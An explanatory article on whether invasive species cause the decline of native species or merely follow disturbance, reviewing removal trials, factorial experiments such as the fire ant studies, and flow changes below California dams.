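Removal trials, including the Cowichan trial, can show whether native plants recover once an invader is gone, but not what caused their decline. Native plants may not recover even if the invader drove their decline, because recovery also depends on how many native plants survive, whether their seed can reach the site, the condition of the soil, and which other alien plants grow nearby.

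Lodgepole pine in southern Chile is probably a driver of native decline, but removing it did not bring native plants back within two years. Foresters planted it in the 1970s and 1980s to stop erosion and supply timber, and it spread from the plantations into open monkey puzzle forest and previously treeless steppe. In study plots at both places, the number and abundance of native species fell as the weight of pine increased. In *Beyond Control*, Fuentes-Lillo, García and colleagues (2026) compared 12 pairs of 100-square-metre plots at each place, after cutting down and removing every pine from one plot in each pair. More light then reached the ground, and the steppe soil became moister, but after two years neither the number of native species nor their abundance had recovered at either place.

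The pine is probably not a passenger, although that result alone would suggest it is, because earlier studies showed that fallen pine needles stop native seedlings from establishing. But the evidence that pine caused the decline in these plots is only correlational, and livestock had also disturbed the steppe.

The opposite can also happen. Removal can help natives that the invader did not originally displace, if it is now keeping them from returning.

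### How often natives recover

*When does invasive species removal lead to ecological recovery?* (Prior, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 151 studies that tracked an ecosystem after an invasive plant or animal was removed. In 31% of cases, the ecosystem did not recover or got worse, for example because other invaders increased. The other 69% includes mixed results as well as recoveries. Plant communities recovered less often than animal populations, so the overall figures overstate how often plants recover.

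Native plants were more likely to recover in places with little human disturbance and few other invaders, as we would expect if habitat damage often holds natives back after the invader is gone. Eradicating the invader worked no better than removing at least 90% of it, so the last few invasive plants were probably not the main obstacle to recovery in most places.

Most plant removal trials are too small and too short to show a slow recovery. Kettenring and Adams (2011), in *Lessons learned from invasive plant control experiments*, found that 51% of the studies they reviewed followed the results for one growing season or less, and most used plots smaller than one square metre. Short trials can also make removal look more effective than it is if they end before the invader returns. Some studies run much longer. For a meta-analysis, Buono and Prior (2022), in *From Islands to Invasions and Beyond!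 Where we will go from here*, collected 185 studies that followed unaided recovery for one to 44 years.

Land managers usually judge removal work by what happens to the invader, which makes the work look more successful than if they judged it by the recovery of native plants. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes of invasive plant control* (Valliere, Parra and Algiers, 2026) cites a review of 56 studies in United States national parks, 87% of which reported a reduction in the target species. The paper's own survey covered 279 infestations in the Santa Monica Mountains, near Los Angeles, that crews had treated over nearly 20 years. By 2023 the invader had declined at about 86% of the sites, and crews had eradicated it at 23%.

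Valliere and colleagues found that native plants generally did better where the invader had declined more, but not everywhere. Native cover was often low even after eradication, unless crews had also actively restored the native plants. The team surveyed the natives only in 2023, so they could not measure how much the natives had increased at each site. Some sites may have had more native plants from the start, which could have made the invader easier to control.

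How much recovery a trial finds also depends on what it measures. Li and Lv (2025), in *How does plant diversity recover after invasive species removal?*, describe a three-year experiment in an abandoned field in China that Canadian goldenrod had overrun. They removed either the goldenrod, the less common invaders, all the invaders or none. Removal increased diversity, but mainly because the remaining species came to share the ground more evenly. New arrivals and fewer local losses contributed less, so a trial that only counted species would have missed much of the recovery.

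### What holds the natives back

After an invasive plant is removed, other alien plants may take the space before natives do. This is called secondary invasion, although ecologists use the term in several ways. In *Secondary invasion*, O'Loughlin and Green (2017) found 73 publications that used the term, only 16 of them in this sense. They prefer to reserve it for invaders that depend on an earlier invader's effects, and to call the spread of aliens after weed control "management-mediated invasion". In the Chilean steppe, alien plants increased after Fuentes-Lillo and colleagues felled the pines, mainly in plots that had contained little pine. The species that spread included sheep's sorrel, which quickly colonises open ground.

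The original invader may also return. *Post-Invasion Recovery of Plant Communities Colonised by Gunnera tinctoria* (Mantoani and Osborne, 2022) compared ways of clearing the giant-leaved herb *G. tinctoria* from coastal grassland in Ireland. Mechanical removal killed most of the mature plants but led to a large increase in seedlings.

Herbicide can kill the native plants it is meant to help. In Booderee National Park, on the coast south of Sydney, park staff spray an invasive shrub called bitou bush with glyphosate from helicopters in winter, when native plants are relatively inactive. Lindenmayer, Wood and colleagues (2015), in *A Long-Term Experimental Case Study of the Ecological Effectiveness and Cost Effectiveness*, found that spraying still reduced nine of the 19 most common native species by 18% to 67%.

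Native seed may be missing, as it was in the Garry oak trial. Only a third of the studies that Kettenring and Adams reviewed replanted natives, although a shortage of native seed was common. In a meta-analysis of 775 studies, *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems*, Thakur, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that invasive plants reduce native plant diversity more the longer they have been present. When an old invasion is cleared, fewer natives are therefore likely to be left to spread into the gaps. Buono and Prior point out that natives may be slow to reach an isolated site, but that the invader may be slow to reach it too.

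Finally, the invader may leave the soil altered. Ecologists call effects that outlast an invader "legacies". Corbin and D'Antonio (2012), in *Gone but Not Forgotten?*, argue that legacies are especially likely where the invader has eliminated other species locally or changed the supply of nutrients, or where its effects combine with pollution or changes in land use. In one study listed in the appendix to *Leaving a trace*, a meta-analysis of 46 publications, an Australian acacia's effects on the soil lasted up to ten years after clearing. Another found that removing Scotch broom, one of the invaders of the Garry oak meadows, worsened its effects on soil chemistry and plant communities.

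Legacies of invasion reduced plant cover or biomass by about 29% on average. The average reduction was 39% for legacies lasting more than five years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 10% to 58%, so it is unclear whether legacies strengthen with time. The number of species hardly changed on average. Legacies may therefore often leave most species present but growing poorly.

### Bitou bush in an Australian national park

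Land managers planted bitou bush on Australian dunes between 1946 and 1968 to hold the sand. At Booderee it spread inland into woodland, and park staff developed a treatment for it. They spray the shrubs, leave them to dry for more than a year and then burn them. The fire makes buried bitou seed germinate, and a second spraying a year later kills the seedlings.

Lindenmayer and colleagues monitored 33 sites from 2007 to 2014, recording the plants in four one-square-metre plots at each. Some sites received the full treatment, some received only part of it, and some had no bitou bush. Staff sprayed half of the sites without bitou bush to measure the effect of herbicide on native plants alone. The park's management plan required staff to treat every infestation, so no invaded sites were left permanently untreated for comparison.

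The full treatment reduced bitou bush to an average of 0.03 plants per plot, compared with 1.09 at invaded sites with no treatment in the previous four years. Its density stayed at or near zero for at least two to three years. Other alien plants did not take its place, probably because there were few in the area. The number of native species rose by about 20% a year, after allowing for recent fire and spraying, and approached the number at uninvaded sites. Nobody had sown seed, so native seed was evidently not as scarce as at Cowichan. Lindenmayer and colleagues concluded that bitou bush was a driver.

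The study's evidence that bitou bush harmed native plants is weaker than it looks. The absence of reinvasion, one of the reasons given, shows only that the treatment worked. The increase in native species is more relevant, but wetter years, or continuing recovery from the grazing and clearing that preceded the park, could have produced some of it. Invaded sites left untreated throughout would have helped to separate these explanations.

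Recent fire increased the number of native species by 17%, while recent spraying reduced it by 14%. Sites that had only burned had 31% more native species than sites with no recent treatment, despite having about four times as many bitou plants. Sites that had received the full treatment had 3% fewer native species than those with no recent treatment. This doesn't rule out a later recovery, since the count includes the short-term damage from spraying, and some of the sites with no recent treatment may have been treated more than four years earlier. But it shows that native species can increase while bitou bush is also increasing.

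Seven of the 19 common native species were less abundant where bitou bush covered more ground, and two were more abundant. So bitou bush probably suppresses some natives, but the trial can't show how much of the overall increase came from removing it.

### Himalayan balsam in German forests and meadows

Himalayan balsam (*Impatiens glandulifera*) is an annual that can grow to three metres on European riverbanks. *Invasive Impatiens glandulifera* tested the plant's effects by removing it from patches it had invaded and planting it in patches it had not. The experiment ran from May to autumn 2016 at four riverside sites around Bayreuth, Germany, two in alder forest and two in abandoned meadow. It used pairs of plots measuring 1.5 metres on each side, with one plot in each pair left alone. The removal trial had 13 pairs and the planting trial had 16.

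Uninvaded plots had about 124 grams more of other plants per square metre than invaded ones. Removing balsam added an average of 17 grams and planting it took away 20, each roughly 15% of that difference. If balsam had caused the whole difference within a season, both changes should have been about 124 grams. Most of the difference may therefore have existed before balsam arrived, perhaps because it invaded patches where other plants already grew poorly.

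The experiment may also underestimate the harm. Planted balsam reached only about half the biomass of balsam that grew naturally, and one season may be too short for its effects to build up. Individual nettles responded more clearly than the community as a whole. They were typically about 60% heavier where the researchers had removed balsam, and 20% lighter where they had planted it. *Impacts of an Invasive Non-Native Annual Weed, Impatiens glandulifera* also reported that, in Britain, the cover of nettles and cleavers more than quadrupled after balsam declined by 63%.

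Neither removal nor planting changed the number of species in the German plots. Invaded plots had started with no fewer species than uninvaded ones, so there were no missing species for removal to bring back. Nettles and cleavers are also common, fast-growing plants, so helping them does little for conservation.

The researchers suggested that balsam is a back-seat driver, partly because it favours disturbed places, but accepted that they could not tell a back-seat driver from an ordinary driver without also restoring the habitat. About three-quarters of the balsam planted in previously uninvaded patches survived, after one round of replacements. This counts against the idea that balsam needs damaged ground, although riverbanks are naturally disturbed and planting helped it past the seedling stage.

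### A root parasite in Chinese grassland

*Pedicularis kansuensis* is a short-lived plant that takes some of its water and nutrients from the roots of its neighbours. It has spread through the Bayinbuluk grassland, an alpine steppe in northwest China where livestock graze in spring and autumn. In *An exotic plant successfully invaded as a passenger driven by light availability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) treat it as alien there and conclude that the passenger model explains its invasion "perfectly".

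Researchers first compared 24 pairs of invaded and uninvaded quadrats, each one metre square. The number of species was similar, but other plants covered only about half as much ground in the invaded quadrats. In a separate trial in a fenced area, the researchers pulled out the *Pedicularis* seedlings from half of 60 invaded quadrats. They measured some of the quadrats in 2014 and the rest in 2015. Removing the seedlings did not change the number of species.

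However, the cover of other plants was significantly higher in the cleared quadrats in both years, though by 2015 the difference was less than about 10%. Removing a true passenger would not have changed their cover. If the fence kept livestock out, the other plants in the cleared quadrats were free of both grazing and *Pedicularis*, and removal might help them less on open pasture.

The evidence supports the passenger model better on how *Pedicularis* invades than on whether it does harm. In a fertiliser experiment, *Pedicularis* made up about 14% of plant cover in untreated plots and 6% in plots with added phosphorus, but was absent from all plots with added nitrogen. Nitrogen had thickened the native grasses, which probably shaded out the seedlings. Dense native cover seems to keep *Pedicularis* out, and Liu and colleagues argue that overgrazing lets it in by thinning that cover. But the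 cleared quadrats suggest that *Pedicularis* also suppresses its neighbours, so the results fit a weak back-seat driver at least as well as a passenger.

### Removal combined with sowing, fire or lighter grazing

Sowing can help natives occupy cleared ground before an invader returns. *Meta-analysis identifies native priority as a mechanism that supports the restoration* (Halassy, Batáry and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of sowing experiments and found that giving natives a head start can reduce the performance of invaders by more than half. This is a good reason to sow soon after clearing, though the figure measures how well the invaders grow, not how fully the native community recovers.

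Sowing or planting natives cannot replace removing an invader that is still suppressing them. *Using Management to Determine Drivers of Alien Plant Invasion* (2015) describes an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which failing to control an invasive herb limited restoration whether or not they planted natives. In Chile, sowing might not be enough even after removal, because pine needles remained on the ground in the forest plots. Fuentes-Lillo and colleagues suggest clearing the needles by hand or with low-intensity fire.

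At Booderee, fire within the previous two years more than doubled the number of bitou plants, because it made their seed germinate. Burning worked well only when staff sprayed the seedlings afterwards. The full treatment cost about A$1,440 per hectare, compared with A$145 for a single spraying, but one spraying still left 0.84 bitou plants per plot and harmed native species. A manager with little money may therefore do better to treat a small area fully than to spray a large area once.

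To control *Pedicularis*, Liu and colleagues recommend less grazing and more nitrogen fertiliser. Their fertiliser experiment supports adding nitrogen in the grassland they studied, although added nitrogen often favours invasive plants elsewhere. They did not vary grazing, so their advice to reduce it depends on their explanation of how the plant invaded.

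## Experiments that vary disturbance and the invader together

At Cowichan, Booderee and many other removal sites, people had altered the land long before anyone removed the invader. Removal trials there can show how much the invader now suppresses native species, but without undamaged plots they can't show whether it could have established on an undamaged site or would have harmed one.

In the simplest factorial experiment, researchers plough half of their plots, then add the invader to half of the ploughed plots and half of the unploughed ones. This gives them plots with disturbance alone, the invader alone, both, and neither. They choose at random which plots to plough and, separately, which plots receive the invader, so disturbance and the invader no longer tend to occur together as they did on the farms around Victoria.

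The design also needs fewer plots. With 40 plots, ten in each combination, researchers can compare 20 disturbed plots with 20 undisturbed ones, and use the same 40 plots to compare 20 with the invader and 20 without. Two separate experiments would need 80 plots to measure both average effects as precisely. The interaction, the extra loss that occurs only when both causes are present, is harder to measure. Because it is a difference between two differences, its margin of error is twice as wide as that of either average effect, so a small factorial trial can miss a large interaction.

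Researchers also have to decide whether to plant the invader or wait for it to arrive. Planting it tests its impact on natives once it is present, while waiting tests whether it can establish at all. The best-known factorial experiment on this question did both.

### Ploughing and fire ants in a Florida forest

The red imported fire ant (*Solenopsis invicta*), a South American species, became established in Mobile, Alabama, in about 1935 and then spread across the southeastern United States. It is most abundant in pastures and along roadsides. Most colonies in Florida have a single queen. Young queens mate in flight, and each then lands, digs a burrow and tries to raise a first brood of workers.

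King and Tschinkel (2008), in *Fire ants and native ants, Part 2*, describe an experiment in the Apalachicola National Forest, a longleaf pine forest near Tallahassee. They mowed some plots, ploughed others and left the rest undisturbed. In each group, they added mature fire ant colonies to some plots, soil without ants to others, and nothing to the rest. They repeated these nine treatments at five sites, using 45 plots of 40 by 40 metres, and followed them for three years.

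The experiment included plots with added soil because planting a colony involves digging a hole and adding earth, which might itself harm native ants. In a separate trial elsewhere in the forest, plots that received only soil had the lowest average number of other ants, although the difference was not statistically significant.

King and Tschinkel stocked the planted plots with colonies they dug up from roadsides. They dug on cool, sunny mornings, when they had the best chance of catching the queen, but about half of the colonies probably lacked one. Twice a year they counted the surviving colonies and added more where numbers were low. By 2006, pitfall traps (small cups sunk level with the ground) caught an average of 24 fire ants each in the planted plots and 1.5 in the others.

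Ploughing alone reduced the ant fauna as a whole, though a few species increased. Fire ants reduced some native species and left others unaffected. Native ants declined more where King and Tschinkel both disturbed the ground and introduced fire ants than where they did only one of these.

In *Fire ants (Solenopsis invicta) and native ants, Part 1*, Tschinkel and King (2008) used the plots without planted colonies to test whether fire ants would establish on their own. They report that fire ants founded colonies at high rates in the ploughed plots, but not in the mowed or undisturbed ones.

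Fire ants could harm native species on intact ground when people put them there, but they rarely got there by themselves. Ploughing increased the harm mainly by letting more fire ants in. King and Tschinkel gave most weight to how the ants become established and called them largely passengers of human activity, while their critics gave more weight to the harm the ants do once present.

### The dispute over the results

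The argument began over another experiment, run at about the same time as the first and described in *Experimental evidence for weak effects of fire ants* (King and Tschinkel 2013). It took place at the western edge of the same forest, in a frequently flooded savanna that fire ants had invaded without any obvious human disturbance. Fire ants there were about a sixth as abundant as in the region's pastures. Over three years, King and Tschinkel added fire ant colonies to five plots, killed colonies with hot water in five, added only soil to five and left five alone. The number of other ants and the number of species did not differ significantly between treatments.

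Stuble, Chick and colleagues (2013), in *Fire ants are drivers of biodiversity loss*, replied that the experiment had failed. Every plot had fire ants, so the experiment could not show how native ants would do without them. In 2006, about one in three ants trapped in the removal plots was still a fire ant. Fire ant numbers differed significantly between treatments only in the first year, and then apparently only between the addition and removal plots. If even a few fire ants can suppress native ants, all the plots would have looked alike.

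Stuble and colleagues said that the 2008 experiment also had no plots free of fire ants. They used its published graphs to argue that fire ants did about as much harm as ploughing. By their reading, the number of native species fell from about 29 to 24 between 2004 and 2006 in undisturbed plots with added fire ants, a loss of about 18%. In disturbed plots without added fire ants, it fell from about 27 to 23, or about 16%.

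Stuble and colleagues also objected to the scale of the experiments. Fire ants had lived in the region for decades and might already have reduced the number of native species available to recolonise a plot. If so, clearing fire ants from small plots for three years would bring back few natives, even if fire ants had caused the original losses. They accepted that limiting habitat alteration was an important first step and that fire ants establish more easily on disturbed ground. But they denied that fire ants need disturbance, since fire ants and seven other alien ants had invaded the undisturbed savanna.

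King and Tschinkel replied in the same journal, in *Fire ants are not drivers of biodiversity change* (2013), that some control plots in the 2008 experiment had no fire ants, but that they had published only averages. In the ploughed plots without planted colonies, fire ants made up 13% of the ants trapped in 2006 and less than 5% in the two previous years, compared with 55 to 75% in the planted plots. They argued that the harm fire ants do depends on their density, so differences this large should reveal an effect even if no plot is free of them.

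This answer works well for the 2008 experiment, where the contrast was large and the planted ants had an effect. It is weaker for the experiments that found no effect. If a few colonies suppress native ants almost as much as many do, killing most of the colonies would help the natives very little, and fire ants would look harmless. King and Tschinkel said they knew of no evidence for such a threshold, but the savanna experiment could not rule one out. They conceded that hot water had worked badly in the savanna's clay soil because it could not reach many of the nest chambers.

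The fire ants that settled in the ploughed plots also complicate the comparison between 18% and 16%, because they may have caused some of the loss that Stuble and colleagues attributed to disturbance. Neither percentage is adjusted for any change in untouched plots over the same period. A drought in 2005 affected all the ants in the savanna, so bad weather could have contributed to both declines.

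King and Tschinkel objected to treating the harm done by planted fire ants as something that happens in nature, though they did not dispute that it was about as great as the harm done by disturbance. They wrote that the harm on undisturbed ground occurred "only because we planted hundreds of mature colonies into native habitat". Fire ants had lived in that part of the forest since the early 1960s, along 1,600 kilometres of maintained roadside. Each roadside colony releases thousands of winged ants five to ten times a year. Mated queens can fly up to five kilometres, and no point in the area is more than one to four kilometres from a maintained road. Yet after almost 50 years, fire ants remained very scarce in the undisturbed forest.

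That is strong evidence against using the 18% to estimate what fire ants have done to the intact forest. It doesn't show that they are passengers on disturbed land, where they live in large numbers. In the 2008 experiment, planted fire ants added to the losses on disturbed ground, which a true passenger would not have done. The planted populations were not unnaturally dense either, since on undisturbed ground they reached about 60 to 70% of the density in highly disturbed habitats such as pasture.

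The best evidence for the passenger model on disturbed land comes from King and Tschinkel (2006), *Experimental evidence that the introduced fire ant ... does not competitively suppress co-occurring ants*. They killed fire ant colonies in pasture with hot water, reducing the population by about 65%, but the other ants, most of which were also aliens, did not increase significantly. This shows that fire ants were not holding back the species still living in the pasture. It is little evidence about the natives that had already gone, which may need both fewer fire ants and better habitat to return.

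King and Tschinkel cited surveys from the 1940s and 1950s, before fire ants arrived, as evidence on whether fire ants had depleted the region's native species. Comparison with more recent work suggested only minor changes in most upland habitats of north and central Florida. Native ants may also be able to recover. At a site in central Texas, fire ants severely reduced the native ants during an invasion in the late 1980s. Morrison (2002), in *Long-term impacts of an arthropod-community invasion by the imported fire ant*, repeated the original survey 12 years later and found that the invasion had largely abated and the native ants had recovered. Native species had evidently survived close enough to return, but the driver model also predicts recovery after the invader declines.

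King and Tschinkel accepted that fire ants might be displacing two closely related native species, and might also prey on native queens trying to found colonies on disturbed ground. If so, ploughing would remove the native colonies and fire ants would help to prevent new ones, which would make fire ants back-seat drivers. A trial that only counts mature colonies competing for food could miss this.

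### What happened to the planted colonies

Fire ant colonies planted in intact forest should persist and spread if the ants are absent only because they rarely reach it, but die out if the habitat itself excludes them. For *The Role of Habitat in the Persistence of Fire Ant Populations*, Tschinkel and King (2013) searched all 45 plots again in 2012, more than six years after the last planting. The average number of colonies in the planted plots had fallen from 10.6 to 2.3, which was not significantly different from the number in unplanted plots.

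The colonies had done worse on undisturbed ground from the start. Over three years, Tschinkel and King planted about 65 colonies in each undisturbed plot, perhaps 30 of them with a queen, and about 10 were present in 2006. They planted about 50 in each of the mowed and ploughed plots, perhaps 25 with a queen, and 12 or 13 were present that year.

By 2012 the fire ants had declined in the mowed and ploughed plots too, but those plots were also less disturbed by then. Plants had grown back, and most of the mowed plots looked like the surrounding forest. Colonies live seven or eight years on average, so Tschinkel and King think that many planted colonies died and no young colonies replaced them.

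The resurvey could not show what would have happened if the disturbance had continued, so Tschinkel and King compared two other places. One was a pine plantation that fire ants had colonised in the 1970s, after foresters broke up the soil. In 1985, there were 29 colonies along 1.6 kilometres of survey lines. By 2012, the ground cover had mostly grown back and only 10 colonies remained. Away from vehicle tracks, the number had fallen from 26 to 5. The other place, a nearby stretch of unpaved road that crews still graded occasionally, went from 27 colonies to 29 over the same period. The comparison covers only one plantation and one stretch of road, so something other than disturbance could explain the difference, but it agrees with the results from the experimental plots.

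One site did not follow the pattern. One of its plots had 26 mounds in 2012, although traps had caught no fire ants there in 2006 and nobody had ploughed it or planted colonies in it. Most of these colonies had several queens. Such colonies reproduce by splitting, so no lone queen has to start a nest. The number of colonies in the planted plots at that site fell only from 32 to 18, while at the other four sites it fell from 127 to 17. The finding that intact forest keeps fire ants out may therefore apply only to the single-queen form.

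### Why young colonies fail on intact ground

Ploughing exposes the soil, removes shade and kills native ants, and any of these changes might help a young queen. In *Ant community and habitat limit colony establishment by the fire ant*, Tschinkel and King (2017) used another factorial experiment to separate their effects. In plots three metres square, they tilled the soil, shaded the ground and poisoned the native ants in every combination. They then planted newly mated queens in some sets of plots and, in others, queens that had just raised their first workers.

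Only 5 of the 980 newly mated queens survived 120 days, and only 5 of the 400 youngest colonies survived about a month. All ten survivors were in plots where Tschinkel and King had poisoned the native ants, and seven of those plots were also tilled. Shade had no clear effect, though the shading may have been too light to matter.

In 2013 they introduced laboratory-grown colonies of 100 to 8,000 workers, and set out baits over the following year to see which ants came. The table shows the percentage of baits with fire ants.

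| Soil | Native ants left alone | Native ants poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Untilled | 12% | 41% |
| Tilled | 26% | 66% |

Poisoning the native ants helped fire ants more than tilling the soil did, and doing both helped them most. Tschinkel and King planted 108 fire ant colonies where they had poisoned the native ants and another 108 where they had not. After 15 months, they found 21 mounds in the poisoned areas and two in the others, and those two may have been there before the experiment.

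In the second trial, Tschinkel and King grouped all the poisoned plots together, 20 metres from the others, to stop native ants from wandering back in. This layout was a weakness because if fire ants happened to do better at that end of the site, the difference would look like an effect of the poison. The 2012 plots did not have this problem, and the survivors there followed the same pattern.

These results support the view that native decline leads to invasion. Fire ants are scarce in intact forest partly because native ants stop young colonies from surviving, probably by eating many of the queens. Ploughing removes that defence. Queens also seek out disturbed ground when they land. *Experimental Evidence That Dispersal Drives Ant Community Assembly In Human-Altered Ecosystems* (King and Tschinkel, 2016) describes such ground as a trap for native species, which seldom establish colonies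 there.

### A factorial removal in South Carolina

Roeder, Resasco and colleagues (2021), in *Testing effects of invasive fire ants and disturbance on ant communities*, removed fire ants from plots in a pine forest that the ants had invaded decades earlier. They set up nine blocks of four plots, each plot 15 metres square. In each block, they broke up the soil in one plot with a disc harrow, poisoned the fire ants in another, did both in a third and left the fourth alone.

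Breaking up the soil had no detectable effect on any of the ants. Poisoning reduced the number of fire ants in traps by 33% after 15 months, and by 51% where the researchers had also disturbed the soil. But the number of other ant species also fell, by more than four per plot, or about 42%.

Those species probably declined because the poison killed them, not because they lost protection from fire ants. The researchers tried to prevent this by luring fire ants with tuna before putting out poisoned bait, and later by placing the bait at fire ant nests under upturned buckets. Even so, one native species, *Pheidole crassicornis*, fell from about 11 ants per plot to fewer than one. Fire ants were present in every plot, so the trial could not measure the effect of the poison alone, as the Booderee study could with its sprayed but uninvaded sites.

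Roeder and colleagues concluded that fire ants and other causes probably act together, because a few species increased after the removal, but these increases are weak support. The clearest was in *Dorymyrmex bureni*, which averaged about 12 ants per plot where the researchers only used poison, 4 in untouched plots, and 4.4 where they used poison and also disturbed the soil. The species might have benefited from having fewer fire ants, or equally from the loss of the other species that the poison killed.

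The trial could not test establishment either. Fire ants may already have been as common as the habitat allowed, in which case harrowing the soil could not have increased their numbers. Any native species that fire ants had already eliminated from the area could not have returned within 15 months. Roeder and colleagues found only 62% of the ant species that a 1970s survey had recorded in the site's old fields and pine forests. Fire ants may have caused some of those losses, but the missing species may still survive in places the researchers did not sample.

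### Cattle and annual grasses in California

Livestock grazing is a different kind of disturbance because it continues while the plants compete. Mediterranean annual grasses now dominate California's grasslands, and they spread while settlers were bringing in large herds. Earlier experiments had mostly compared these grasses with native perennial bunchgrasses. HilleRisLambers and colleagues asked why the Mediterranean grasses had also displaced native annuals, which have the same short life cycle and should tolerate grazing about as well.

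Researchers ran one experiment in a cattle pasture in Santa Barbara County. In each of five blocks, they killed the existing plants, harrowed the soil and fenced cattle out of one half. They then sowed six alien grasses and five native annuals, which included grasses and wildflowers. Each half-block had one plot for each of the 11 species alone and one plot with all of them mixed, for a total of 120 plots.

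The single-species plots tested whether the aliens were better competitors. According to a standard theory of competition, the species that reduces a scarce resource to the lowest level, or has the lowest R*, should win because it can survive at levels too low for its rivals. HilleRisLambers and colleagues measured nitrogen, phosphorus, moisture and light in the ungrazed plots and found no difference between native and alien species.

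Natives and aliens were equally abundant in the mixed plots without cattle, but aliens overwhelmingly dominated the plots with cattle. Aliens also lost less to grazing than natives did when each species grew alone, perhaps because they had evolved alongside cattle for longer. But how much a species lost when growing alone did not predict how it would do in the grazed mixture. R* for nitrogen and light predicted which species would dominate without cattle, but not with them. Grazing therefore seems to have changed how the plants competed, as well as removing more leaves from some species than from others.

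HilleRisLambers and colleagues concluded that cattle may largely have driven the displacement of native annuals. Their experiment makes it unlikely that these aliens are superior competitors in general, but its design limits what it can show about the past displacement. The main comparison depends on ten mixed plots, five with cattle and five without, over one growing season. The researchers sowed the same weight of seed for each species, which removed any advantage the aliens have from producing or spreading more seed. They also chose native species that are still widespread. This excluded any natives that the alien grasses had driven out of the area, so the trial may have tested the natives best able to live with them.

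The experiment also didn't measure how much harm the alien grasses do under grazing. That would require grazed plots with a mixture of natives and no aliens. If the natives did just as badly there, cattle would be the whole cause and the grasses would be passengers. If the natives did much better, the grasses would be adding to the harm, and they would be back-seat drivers because they need cattle to dominate.

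### Establishment and impact

The evidence that disturbance helps fire ants establish is stronger than the evidence about their impact afterwards. To test establishment, King and Tschinkel only had to plough randomly chosen plots and count the fire ants caught in traps. To test impact, they had to choose how many fire ants to add, and that choice partly determined how much harm they found.

An invader can establish most easily in one place and do the most harm per individual in another. *The effects of an invasive seaweed on native communities* describes a global meta-analysis in which alien seaweeds tended to harm native seabed communities where human impact was low, but had neutral or even positive effects where it was high. Badly damaged places may have few sensitive species left to lose. If fire ants follow the same pattern, their total effect might be greatest where disturbed and intact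 land meet, because many fire ants would live close to many native species there. Tschinkel and King expect the largest effects on land that people have altered and along the edges of neighboring natural areas.

The evergreen vine *Euonymus fortunei* may also be a back-seat driver, an invader that needs disturbance to establish and then harms native species. Results from Bauer, Rutherford and colleagues suggest that it blocks new native plants more than it displaces established ones, but they do not show that it needs disturbed forest. A factorial trial could test this by planting the vine in intact forest and in forest with thinned native ground plants, with matching plots of each left without the vine. If the vine is a back-seat driver, it should spread only in the thinned forest, and the thinned plots with the vine should then have fewer native seedlings than those without it.

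The most useful missing trial on fire ants would measure the harm they do at the densities they reach by themselves. Researchers would plough a set of plots, plant no colonies, and let fire ants settle in half of them while killing every new colony in the other half. They could use hot water, which kills only the treated nests and works well in sandy soil like that of the 2008 sites. The difference in native ants between the two halves would be the loss that fire ants add to the loss from ploughing. The trial would have to run for longer than three years, since fire ants made up only 13% of the ants in the unplanted ploughed plots by the end of the 2008 experiment. Researchers would also need to keep disturbing the ground to stop the forest from recovering.

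## Non-native fishes below dams, and what happens when the flow is changed

Researchers can't assign dams to California's rivers at random, as they can assign ploughing to plots. Dams, non-native fishes and losses of native fishes tend to occur together across whole regions, and any of the causal models could explain that pattern. A better test is to survey the fish before and after people change how a dam releases water or remove the dam.

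### How a dam favours alien fish

A river's flow regime is the size, timing and variability of its flow through the year. In northern California most rain falls in winter and spring, so undammed streams flood then and shrink over the summer. The floods vary enormously in size but come at a predictable season, and the life cycles of native fishes match it. Most spawn between mid-February and mid-April, when rising water prompts them to.

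Kiernan, Moyle and Crain (2012), in *Restoring native fish assemblages to a regulated California stream*, describe how dams favor alien fish over natives. A dam stores the winter and spring water, so the rise in flow that prompts native fish to spawn is weak or missing, and they produce fewer young. Many of the aliens are sunfishes and basses, which nest on the bottom and breed best when the flow is steady. Floods that would sweep them away also become rarer. If the dam diverts water to farms and towns, the little that remains downstream collects in warm, slow pools, which suit bass, sunfish and carp better than most natives. The reservoir is also full of alien fish, and some of them wash downstream when it spills.

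All but the last of these changes could reduce native fish even if non-native fish did them no harm. An abundance of bass in a dammed river, like an abundance of orchard grass in a ploughed meadow, therefore doesn't show whether the non-native species caused the native decline.

Dams can cool a river as well as warm it. According to the Hydropower Reform Coalition's *A River Reborn* (2025), reservoirs on the Klamath River made the water too warm in late summer and autumn, when salmon return to spawn, and too cold in spring, when young salmon leave for the sea. A dam that releases water from deep in its reservoir can keep the river below it cold enough to stop non-native warm-water fishes from breeding.

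### Putah Creek

In 1957 the US Bureau of Reclamation built two dams on Putah Creek, west of Sacramento. The upper dam holds back a large reservoir, Berryessa, and the lower one, 13 km downstream, diverts most of the water into a canal. From 1970, a fixed schedule of releases kept only about 5 km of the creek below the lower dam permanently flowing. In the summer of 1989, during a drought, more than 32 km of the creek dried up and many fish died.

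A local group sued under a state law that requires dam owners to keep the fish below their dams in good condition. In 1996 the court ordered a 50% increase in the minimum release, and in May 2000 the two sides settled with the Putah Creek Accord. The accord requires a three-day pulse of water in February or March to start spawning, followed by a month of raised flow. It also requires an autumn pulse to attract salmon and, except in severe droughts, enough water to keep the whole creek flowing all year. All its measures for fish concern the flow. The accord restored the natural timing of the flow but not its natural volume, and according to Jacinto, Fangue and colleagues, people still divert 95% of the water.

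Every autumn, biologists surveyed six sites, from just below the lower dam to 30 km downstream. They stunned the fish with an electric current, counted them and put them back. They did eight surveys before the Accord and nine after it. Natives outnumbered aliens only at the site nearest the dam at the start, but dominated more than 20 km of the creek by the end. Their share of the fish had risen by 39% at the site 16 km below the dam and by 49% at the site 21 km below it.

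Some natives became more numerous, especially the Sacramento sucker and the Sacramento pikeminnow, so the native share did not rise only because there were fewer non-natives.

### The wet years before the settlement

Most of the recovery happened before the Accord. A run of wet years began in 1997, and the reservoir overflowed, sending floods down the creek. By 1999 the native share had already risen greatly at the four upper sites. In *Effects of Flow Regime on Fish Assemblages in a Regulated California Stream* (2001), Marchetti and Moyle also found more native fish and fewer alien fish at higher flows in surveys from 1994 to 1998.

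The gains of 39% and 49% therefore partly reflect how badly natives were doing in the early 1990s and do not measure what changed in 2000. At the 16 km site, the mix of species after the Accord did not differ significantly from the mix before it. A 1996 court order had already raised the minimum flow by half, so management also changed during the wet years, which makes the comparison even less clear.

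The Accord could not have supplied floods of that size. Its spring pulse peaks at 4.2 cubic metres per second, little more than 1% of the average of 325 that the lower dam released on one day in January 1997. Floods probably cleared out many of the non-native fish, and the Accord then helped the native fish keep their gains. Kiernan and colleagues thought the floods and the Accord were probably both critical.

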